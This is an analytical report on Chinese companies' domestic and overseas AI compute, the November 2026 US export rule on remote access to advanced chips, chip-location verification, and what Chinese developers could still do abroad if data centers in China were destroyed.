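Corvino first estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would require about 237,000 H100e running constantly. Real servers are idle part of the time, so at 55 percent use the companies would need about 431,000. For training, Corvino took the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised them by half because Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute, and scaled the result up to the whole industry. That added 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only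 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million H100e.

The agreement with Zakaria is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be working. It would be 5.6 million if 10 percent were working and 1.9 million if 30 percent were. Corvino also seems to allow for idle inference chips twice, in the 55 percent figure and again in the 20 percent figure. Dividing the 237,000 directly by 20 percent and adding the training chips gives only 1.3 million.

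In principle, subtracting the chips Chinese companies have at home from an estimate of their total demand could show how much computing power they rent. Corvino's total minus Zakaria's domestic figure of 1.8 million leaves about 1 million overseas. But Corvino's range allows for anything from under 100,000 to 3.8 million overseas, so the comparison supports a total in the low millions and is almost no help in estimating the share abroad.

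China's AI compute had reached 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of the country's National Data Administration. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) If the speech refers to calculations on 16-bit numbers, as Chinese statistics on AI compute usually do, the total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, a little below Zakaria's figure for chips in China. If it refers to 8-bit numbers, the total is equivalent to half as many H100s, and more than half of the compute available to Chinese companies would be abroad.

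### Ownership, location and use

Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, China contains about 10 percent, and Chinese companies can use about 14 percent. These figures differ because a company in one country can own a chip that is located in a second country and used by a company in a third.

The 5 percent comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers had openly bought by the end of 2025. It excludes smuggled chips and anything that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip toward the cloud company that provides it, not the developer that uses it. The 10 percent is Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of where chips have ended up. The 14 percent is Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e divided by the 20 million sold worldwide.

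If ByteDance rents an Nvidia chip in Johor from a Malaysian company that owns it, the chip counts toward Chinese use, but not toward Chinese ownership or the compute in China. A smuggled chip in Shanghai counts toward Chinese use and the compute in China, but not toward Epoch's figure for Chinese ownership.

The estimates roughly account for the gaps between the percentages. Just over 5 percent of the world total of 20 million H100e is a little over 1 million. Adding about 200,000 for the smaller Chinese designers that Epoch's ownership figure omits, and 660,000 for Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, gives 1.9 million, or between 9 and 10 percent of the total. Adding Zakaria's 1 million for remote access raises the share to between 14 and 15 percent. The match is partly luck, since the estimates cover slightly different periods and chips.

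Mixing the measures can make overseas compute look more or less important than it is. King writes that the million overseas chips in Zakaria's estimate would increase the compute China can access by at least 80 percent. The increase is 56 percent when measured against Zakaria's own figure for chips in China. King's baseline is evidently smaller, probably because it leaves out smuggled chips.

American AI developers also use far more compute than they own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million, nearly all of it rented. Together they used slightly more than Zakaria estimates for all companies in China combined. His estimate of Chinese companies' overseas compute is about the same as the amount Meta's AI lab alone used. Epoch's usage estimates cover five American developers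 and no Chinese ones, so there is no equivalent figure for Alibaba or ByteDance.

### What would change the share

The overseas share depends as much on the estimates for chips in China as on those for chips abroad, and the smuggling estimate is the most uncertain of these. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by how much each sells. Combining the two methods gives the median of 660,000.

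If Epoch's median replaces Zakaria's smuggling figure, the overseas share falls only from 36 to 34 percent. At the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million H100e, it falls to 26 percent. Chinese companies would then have more compute in total, but a larger share of it would be in China.

Some chips counted as overseas compute may actually be in China. Bloomberg reported, according to Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s (H100e). If those chips are in China but were counted as overseas, correcting the error would lower the overseas share to 32 percent without changing the total. If they were also counted as smuggled chips, the total is too high because it includes them twice.

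Trade statistics suggest that this is a real problem. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per chip in the Aolani plan, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 46,000 B200s, equivalent to more than 100,000 H100s. This is only a rough indication of scale, because not every server contains AI chips and customs officers in the two countries can classify the same server differently.

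Analysts can also overstate current compute by counting chips that are not yet running. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's future compute in contracts of five to seven years. Counting ByteDance's conditional plan with Aolani as installed would alone add 8 or 9 percent to Zakaria's median estimate of overseas compute. The delay between sale and use causes a smaller error. Epoch generally counts a chip once the chipmaker has sold it, often to a server assembler, and it can take months more before the chip is running in a data center. This delay affects counts of chips in China too.

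Finally, the H100e is an imperfect unit. Zakaria rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at 77 percent of an H100 based on its specifications, but DeepSeek measured 60 percent. Marking down all Chinese-designed chips by the same proportion would raise the overseas share to 39 percent. The H100e may also underrate the H20, which does arithmetic slowly but moves data in and out of memory very quickly. Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 for running models. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would put the overseas share at about 25 percent. Overseas compute therefore probably makes up a larger share of Chinese companies' training capacity than of their inference capacity.

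| Assumption | In China (million H100e) | Overseas (million H100e) | Overseas share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's central estimates | 1.82 | 1.03 | 36% |
| Remote access at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range | 1.82 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Remote access at the top of ChinaTalk's range | 1.82 | 1.80 | 50% |
| King's lower bound for rented compute | 1.82 | 0.67 | 27% |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 2.02 | 1.03 | 34% |
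| Top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling | 2.96 | 1.03 | 26% |
| Megaspeed's missing chips moved from overseas to China | 1.93 | 0.92 | 32% |
| Chinese-designed chips marked down | 1.62 | 1.03 | 39% |
| Each H20 counted as one H100 | 3.09 | 1.03 | 25% |

Each row of the table changes one input. If every one of Zakaria's figures were wrong and all the errors pushed the overseas share in the same direction, it could be as low as 17 percent or as high as 61 percent, but that many errors are unlikely to all push the same way.

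### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI tracks 96 large data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements, and uses their power capacity to estimate how many chips they could hold. It concentrates on the biggest sites, and in *Largest AI Data Center* it put its coverage at about 26 percent of the world's AI compute in March 2026. TechSpot reports Epoch's estimate that data centers missing from news coverage, rumors and existing databases accounted for about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025.

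The largest known site in a host country is in Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it had 584,000 H100e in October 2026, about twice as much as in April. It has the fifth-largest power capacity of any AI data center that Epoch tracks. Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown. If Chinese companies used all of the site's compute, it would equal more than half of Zakaria's estimate for all their overseas compute, and his estimate would probably be out of date.

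The DayOne site and the ByteDance and Oracle cluster may be the same machines. According to a trade article carried by BeBeez, DayOne works with Oracle to serve ByteDance. Epoch's total is also close to the size that SemiAnalysis reportedly expected for the cluster. But DayOne has other sites and other customers, so the overlap is not certain. If they are the same machines, counting the site and the cluster separately could easily overstate the total by half a million H100e.

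Companies in host countries disclose a lot because they want customers and investors, but they often leave out the tenant's name. DayOne announced a partnership on the Indonesian island of Batam with a "leading global tech company". Oracle announced a cloud region there, and press reports later said it was leasing data centers from DayOne in Indonesia. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) uses such evidence to estimate 84,000 H100e there, with Oracle as the owner. The Oracle customers using the chips have not been publicly identified.

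Official totals for data center permits and power contracts in Malaysia mostly measure planned capacity, because many approved data centers are not yet operating and much of the reserved electricity is not needed. Press reports are often better for identifying users. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* used satellite images to show how quickly Johor had changed, and it named ByteDance and Oracle among the companies building there. Most of what the public knows about individual leases comes from journalists with access to contracts or insiders.

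Satellites can photograph sites in China just as well as sites abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses images, company statements and local government notices to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, about a seventh of the Johor site's total. The owner of that site is clear, but even inside China, Epoch cannot always be sure which company is behind a cluster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes one of the biggest clusters Epoch has found, also in Inner Mongolia, with 123,000 H100e that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses.

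Official Chinese records sometimes disclose plans to use restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes Bloomberg's finding that local authorities, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, had approved projects relying on chips that nobody could legally export to them. These approvals don't show that the chips ever arrived. Purchase records are stronger evidence, but they cover little. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched six months of them and found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4 million. That is less than half a percent of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. C4ADS counted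 only chips named in the documents and says its totals almost certainly understate the true volume.

Overall, outsiders still know less about compute in China than about the compute Chinese companies use abroad. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. Foreign lenders, chip suppliers and tenants in Johor have their own reasons to keep records and sometimes publish them. A Chinese company running Huawei chips for its own use may have no such partners.

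Outsiders can't reliably tell who uses the chips in either place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't show who is using it, because customers can reach many machines through cloud services. TechSpot reports that Epoch has conceded it can study a site thoroughly and still be "in the dark" about its users. A building's size and power supply limit the number of chips inside, but they don't show whether ByteDance is renting all of them or a tenth.

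It is even harder to find out what the chips are used for. Operators sometimes describe a site's purpose. VNET, for example, said its Ulanqab campus was oriented toward large language models and would handle training requests. But the same Nvidia chips can be used to train a model one month and to run one for customers the next, and the operator may not know about the change.

Governments may know more than the public does. Zakaria hopes that Washington keeps a credible secret estimate, but King is not aware of any cloud provider that gives the US government a figure for its Chinese customers. 박 reports that the November 2026 rule bases license requirements on who uses the computing power, including Chinese companies that obtain it through intermediaries. The rule also sets reporting conditions for American companies that want an exemption from the stricter licensing in five countries. Malaysia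 is considering a law to oversee how data centers operate and use advanced chips. The US rule or the Malaysian law could give officials a list of users for the first time, but neither government has promised to publish one.

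## How far do US export rules reach Chinese use of data centers abroad?

US export rules give Washington strong control over a foreign data center's future chip purchases but much weaker control over the chips it already has. Until November 2026, the rules hardly covered renting out chips. A Malaysian company that had bought Nvidia chips legally could let ByteDance use them over a network without US approval. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a modest amount of computing power. Data centers that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

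### Why renting was legal

BIS's Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and technology. They can require a license when an item leaves the United States, moves between two foreign countries, or changes hands within a foreign country. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. Covered chips remain under US jurisdiction when resold, so a Malaysian owner who wants to sell a used Nvidia server to a buyer in Shenzhen needs a US license, just as Nvidia would.

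Renting out a chip's computing power does not require shipping the chip to the customer. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS also took the view that no software export occurred if a foreigner used a program on an American server but could not download it or obtain its code.

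The original chip ban of October 2022 depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Since November 2023, BIS has required exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever it takes delivery. But when a Chinese company rents chips, the foreign operator takes delivery, so the 2023 change made renting more attractive compared with buying.

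BIS described one exception in May 2025, warning that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese customer's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training, such as ByteDance's, remained legal.

The rules had become inconsistent by early 2026. That January, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling H200-class chips to China but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, meaning officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting permission to own an H200 in Shanghai than in Johor, even though it could rent a much faster B200 in Johor without permission.

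### Earlier attempts to change the rules

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide spread of AI chips with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The 36,000-chip cluster in the Aolani plan could perform that many operations in about five weeks, assuming it sustained 40 percent of its rated speed on 16-bit numbers.

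The control on weights was meant to restrict sending finished models back to China, which other US rules don't cover. It would have had little effect on Chinese developers that publish their weights, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot often do. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the control never took effect in practice.

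The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, two Republican and two Democratic senators are behind the Senate version, and the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Its supporters thought BIS lacked clear authority over the cloud, which helps explain why the November rule takes a less direct approach than the bill.

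When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether it had also suspended the older requirement based on a buyer's headquarters. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the enforcement pause applied only to transactions that did not involve companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the guidance as clarifying a requirement in force since 2023. The guidance made it riskier to sell chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad but did not change the rules for ordinary leases.

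### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It refers to AI chips as "super intelligence" semiconductors because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The phrase covers ordinary Nvidia data center chips and is unrelated to the superintelligence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss.

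The rule controls chips according to how a data center will use them, rather than treating logging in to a server as an export. Before shipping, a supplier has to consider whether the data center will give Chinese companies, directly or through intermediaries, access to more than 12 million in aggregate TPP. If the supplier knows that it will, it needs a license. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out who the tenants are.

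The requirement applies to customers from Macau and from every country in Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list includes China, and for these purposes China includes Hong Kong. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese.

An operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing one cluster between several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The alert suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also advises companies to comment on the threshold and the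 method for adding up compute, so both may change.

The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips for a European customer, loses that customer and rents the chips to Alibaba instead. US export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. The operator would need a license before giving Alibaba access above the threshold, even if it wasn't party to the original export. The rule also applies to American chips built into a foreign-made server, because suppliers can't use the exemption that export rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

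BIS doesn't count commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, because it reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This matters a good deal for ByteDance because TikTok depends on one. But ByteDance could switch many of the same chips to training a language model, so its supplier would need to know in some detail how it was using them.

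The rule separately requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because BIS thinks these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement excludes chips for companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

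The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in any place where a license is required to have advanced chips made abroad. Otherwise, a company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips could order its own chips through a design firm in Singapore or Malaysia.

A conditional 30-day exemption covers qualifying shipments already on their way. Data centers that were giving Chinese companies access above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule is already in force, but BIS will accept comments until January 19 and could still revise it.

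The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to interpret, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Licensing officers may therefore need guidance from the White House or Treasury on hard cases, which could slow their decisions.

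### How low is the threshold?

The threshold of about 760 H100s is equivalent to between 304 and 330 B200s, depending on the version. Aolani planned to use 72-chip racks, so a customer with four racks would stay below the threshold and one with five would exceed it.

A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny compared with a frontier training cluster but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. A cluster of 760 H100s could do the same work in about five months. With one, a small lab could fine-tune models, run experiments or train a model like V3 without its supplier needing a license under the remote access provision. V3 dates from 2024, though, and frontier training runs have become much larger since.

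The clusters that journalists have linked to Chinese companies are all well above the threshold.

| Customer and operator | Approximate H100e | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of threshold | Extra license for new chips because of the country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indosat (Indonesia) | 5,300 to 5,800 | 84 to 91 million | 7 to 8 | Yes |
| Tencent, Datasection (Japan) | 34,500 to 37,500 | 545 to 593 million | 45 to 49 | No |
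| ByteDance, Aolani (Malaysia, planned) | 83,000 to 90,000 | 1.3 to 1.4 billion | 109 to 119 | Yes |
| ByteDance, Oracle (Johor, forecast for the whole cluster) | 575,000 to 625,000 | 9.1 to 9.9 billion | 757 to 823 | No, if the exporter files its reports |

INF Tech's cluster is seven or eight times the threshold, even though Tan considered it far too small to train a new frontier model. Indosat would have to divide the chips between at least eight unlinked sites to keep each site below the threshold. The chips could then no longer work together efficiently on one training run, though inference would suffer much less. A Chinese company that needed chips for inference might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for 7,000 in total, but the operators would have to be independent in practice as well as on paper.

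The rule affects both Aolani's planned cluster and its existing lease. The new B200s would need a license both because they are going to Malaysia and because ByteDance would use them. Aolani's existing hardware, worth about $100 million, probably also exceeds the threshold if ByteDance uses most of it. It could amount to fewer than 760 H100s only if each chip and its share of the server had cost more than $130,000, several times the usual price.

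Oracle can bring new chips into Malaysia under the exclusion for American companies, but the exclusion does not exempt it from the rule on Chinese users. If ByteDance used as little as an eight-hundredth of the forecast Johor cluster for anything other than recommendations, it would be near or above the threshold. Oracle's advantage over Aolani is therefore much smaller in serving ByteDance than in serving Microsoft or a Malaysian bank.

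The rule appears to leave a large gap for data centers in the United States itself. It controls exports, movements between foreign countries and transfers within them. Delivering an Nvidia chip to a data center in Virginia is none of these, even if a Chinese company will use the chip remotely. The Remote Access Security Act is aimed partly at such cases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, it would clarify that certain kinds of foreign access to compute hosted in the United States fall under export controls. Until a law or another rule covers such cases, Chinese companies may find it legally simpler to rent some chips in the United States than in Malaysia.

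### New chips and chips already installed

The US government's power is greatest before the chips are delivered. Nvidia and the large server makers have much more to lose from breaking export rules than from losing one Malaysian customer. If BIS refuses a license for the Aolani cluster, Aolani has no comparable legal supplier, because TSMC also makes the best chips of Nvidia's American competitors.

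Once the chips are running, BIS can't take them back. An operator that gives a new Chinese customer access without the required license breaks US law, and willful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. But a Malaysian executive who stays in Malaysia is hard to prosecute, and some host governments, including Singapore's, do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. BIS can more easily put the operator on the Entity List, which would cut off its supply of American technology.

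The legal case for requiring a license is weaker still for a lease that began before the rule. The operator has not changed how it uses the chips, so it is hard to see what new transfer would need a license. Under the rule, operators who do not get one within 90 days will "face future export restrictions". These would withhold an operator's future chips without directly taking away the ones it has.

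The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator accused of breaking the law before November 2026 would have an obvious defense, because BIS had maintained since 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. But the operator would also have to show that it had not supplied chips to a prohibited owner or for a prohibited military use.

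An operator with a good legal argument may still decide to comply. The Export Control Reform Act, the main US law in this area, exempts export controls from most of the usual court review of federal rules. A company could still claim that BIS had exceeded its powers under the law or violated the Constitution, but it would probably need new chips long before a court ruled.

For this reason, much depends on the operator's plans. Aolani wanted to grow 25-fold with Nvidia hardware, so it needed to keep its supply. An operator with one cluster, one Chinese tenant and a five-year lease might risk losing its supply, though it would then have to manage without replacement chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted training more than a hundred times in 54 days. A large cluster with spares can survive such failures for a long time, but it gradually shrinks.

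An existing cluster also becomes outdated. If frontier training runs keep growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, a cluster just large enough for one today will provide less than a quarter of what a developer needs a year from now. Control over new shipments therefore gives control over frontier training within a year or two, but it would do much less in a crisis that lasted a few weeks.

The rule could become a near-total ban or a registration system, depending on how BIS handles license applications. BIS will review applications to serve Chinese users case by case, a more lenient standard than its presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. Federal procedures give officials 90 days to resolve most license applications or refer them to the president, but officials do not always meet that limit. An operator that applied the day the rule took effect might therefore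 not get an answer until around the February deadline.

### Can anyone locate or switch off a chip remotely?

A data center operator can cut off a Chinese customer's access to its chips within minutes by closing the customer's accounts. This leaves the hardware intact, so the operator can then give the chips to someone else. The US government can order Oracle to do this in Johor, but it has no such direct authority over Aolani or Indosat.

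Nvidia could in theory build chips that stop working on command, but in August 2025 it said its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. It was responding to Chinese regulators' questions about alleged backdoors in the H20 and to American proposals for built-in controls. If that is still true of the installed chips, Nvidia cannot turn off a cluster in Malaysia at the US government's request. It can withhold technical support and new software, but the chips would keep running with the software they have.

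Some researchers have proposed chips that need a new digital permit every few months to keep working at full speed. A government could then disable a cluster by letting its permit expire. This would work only for chips designed with the feature. The feature would also give hackers a new target and give the Chinese government a good reason to tell its companies to avoid American chips altogether.

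Finding out where a chip is would be easier than switching it off. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. That December, Nvidia described optional software that lets data center owners monitor their chips and can help confirm where they are. One method is to send a chip a message that only it can answer correctly, then time the reply. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

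A slow reply proves less than a fast one, since the network may be congested. The check also requires the owner to connect the chip and run the software. A smuggler could unplug the chip, but regular checks would at least show that it had stopped responding. Such checks would have helped investigators looking for Megaspeed's servers.

Checks on a chip's location would not reveal a Chinese tenant, because a chip that Aolani rents to ByteDance is where Aolani declared it would be. To detect remote use, BIS needs customer records, contracts or payment data, most of which the operator holds. It also has to recognize a Chinese company behind a subsidiary or broker.

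### Should the United States cut access?

Supporters of the controls argue that it makes little sense to stop Nvidia from shipping a chip to Shanghai while letting an engineer in Shanghai use the same chip in Johor. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. Closing off this access could have a large effect, since overseas chips probably provide about a third of Chinese companies' compute. BIS also argues that Chinese models trained on American chips could support weapons development, cyberattacks and spying.

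Critics worry that Washington will lose leverage if it cuts Chinese developers off from rented American chips now. As long as the developers depend on those chips, the US government can threaten to take them away, for instance during a dispute over Taiwan. But the developers use the chips in the meantime, and they can bring the trained models home before any crisis starts. The threat is also weaker if neither Washington nor Nvidia can switch off chips that a foreign company owns. Case-by-case licensing might preserve some leverage, but only if BIS approved some limited leases that it could later refuse to renew.

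Cutting access could also leave the United States with less information. When a Chinese developer rents chips from Oracle, an American company can see how many it uses and when. Outsiders can see less of what a developer does if it moves to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. This is a reasonable argument for reporting requirements but a weak one for leaving leases unregulated, because Washington apparently received no such figures from cloud companies before the rule. An operator that applies for a license to serve ByteDance will have to describe the arrangement to BIS. The government may therefore learn more by approving some leases than it did when they were unregulated, as long as customers don't switch to operators who conceal their leases.

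Another objection is that the rule will push Chinese developers toward Chinese chips. Every contract that ByteDance moves from Nvidia to Huawei gives Huawei money to improve its products and ByteDance's engineers a reason to adapt their software. In the short run, however, more orders can't remove the limits on Huawei's production, and Beijing was already pushing companies to use Chinese chips. The objection becomes much stronger if Chinese factories overcome those limits, because the United States would then have given up a large market just as its competitor became able to serve it.

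Restricting remote access would also hurt American companies. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that restrictions would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military technology, but would also limit innovation in the United States. Cloud companies would lose Chinese customers and have to investigate others more closely. The loss may be modest while chips are scarce, because Oracle can rent the same chips to someone else. It would be larger if chips were plentiful, and small operators that borrowed against a Chinese lease could fail even when demand is strong.

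On balance, the case for controlling large clusters is stronger than the case for leaving them alone, because the main argument for waiting assumes that Washington could cut off access quickly when it needed to. The evidence does not favor banning every lease, since a small or closely monitored one adds little to China's frontier training and might provide useful information. The rule allows for such leases, but whether they go ahead will depend on how BIS handles applications.

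### The first effects

BIS blacklisted Megaspeed within a week of the rule taking effect. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported the decision on November 23. The decision came on the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The listing covers the Singapore parent and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran chips for Alibaba.

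Suppliers now need a license to provide the seven listed companies with anything that falls under US export rules, not just AI chips, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the order, notes that BIS did not conclude that Megaspeed had diverted chips. BIS could act on a risk alone, without waiting for the criminal investigation, which may take years to establish what happened.

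Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers. It discourages server makers and resellers from dealing with the group and makes spare parts harder to get. It does not remove the chips Megaspeed already has or automatically end Alibaba's access to them. The case shows other operators in Southeast Asia that the United States can quickly cut off a company's supplies without proving anything in court.

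Chinese companies reportedly rushed to rent capacity abroad before the rule was issued. Those that secured chips already running can use them until at least February, and perhaps longer if the data center operators are willing to defy BIS. Those that reserved chips for delivery in 2027 may have gained very little, because the supplier needs a license even if the contract is already signed.

Chinese companies have also reportedly moved part of their 2027 budgets to domestic chips. Critics of the rule predicted this reaction, but the budgets are only plans. If Huawei and its competitors can't deliver enough chips, buyers will bid up the price, and some of the money may go to smugglers or to operators abroad that vet their customers less carefully.

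## If an attack were confined to China, what could Chinese developers still do abroad?

If an attacker destroyed the large data centers in China but left the overseas ones alone, a developer with a big cluster abroad could probably finish the training run it had started there and begin another. Serving its users in China would be much harder, because most of the chips used to serve them are in China. How long the developer could continue would depend mainly on the cluster's operator and the host government, since the machines could run for many months without help from China.

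In this scenario, China would still have its engineers, offices and small server rooms, and at least some of the cables out of the country, though it might lose these in a wider war.

Overseas compute would matter for a long time because China could not quickly replace the chips it lost. Since the November rule, TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them toward much older manufacturing processes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia is "no longer shipping" even the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

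### What a training run needs

A training run already under way abroad has nearly everything it needs in the host country, but one in China would stop, and the developer could resume it elsewhere only with prior preparation.

| What the run needs | Where it is before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Connected cluster | Abroad, if the developer has a lease | Keeps running, but the developer can't quickly get another |
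| Training data | On the cluster, for runs abroad | Developers can collect web text again, but may lose private data kept only in China |
| Saved model weights | Usually where the developer trained the model | Copies abroad survive |
| Code | On clusters and engineers' computers | Easy to move |
| Engineers | Mostly in China | Can log in from China or travel |
| Power | The host country's grid | Unaffected |
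| Vendor support | The operator, server makers and Nvidia | Server makers and Nvidia probably stop if Washington objects |
| Payment | The Chinese parent or a foreign subsidiary | US sanctions or cautious banks could block it |

The amount of work lost in an attack would depend largely on whether the developer had saved recent copies of its model abroad. To resume an interrupted training run, the developer would need both the model's weights and the running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter. In a common setup, these total about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, which would take about 31 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer that regularly sent such copies abroad might lose a few days of work, while one that kept them all in the same Chinese data center would have to start again from an older model.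 Moving a run from Huawei chips to Nvidia chips would add delay, because the two use different software.

Engineers' access to the overseas clusters would be less of a problem. Sending commands to a distant cluster takes very little bandwidth, and ByteDance and Alibaba both have staff in Singapore. A small Beijing lab would depend more on its connection to the cluster or on getting people out of China.

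Losing Nvidia's help would hurt the developer more than losing its spare parts, at least at first. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), calls it an open secret that Nvidia works directly with Chinese labs to help them optimize models and chips. Washington could end that help quickly. The November rule already covers software and technology associated with the chips, as Morrison Foerster notes.

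New hardware has become hard to get even without a war. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that Nvidia has asked the manufacturers it works with to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro reportedly can't fill existing orders there. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary.

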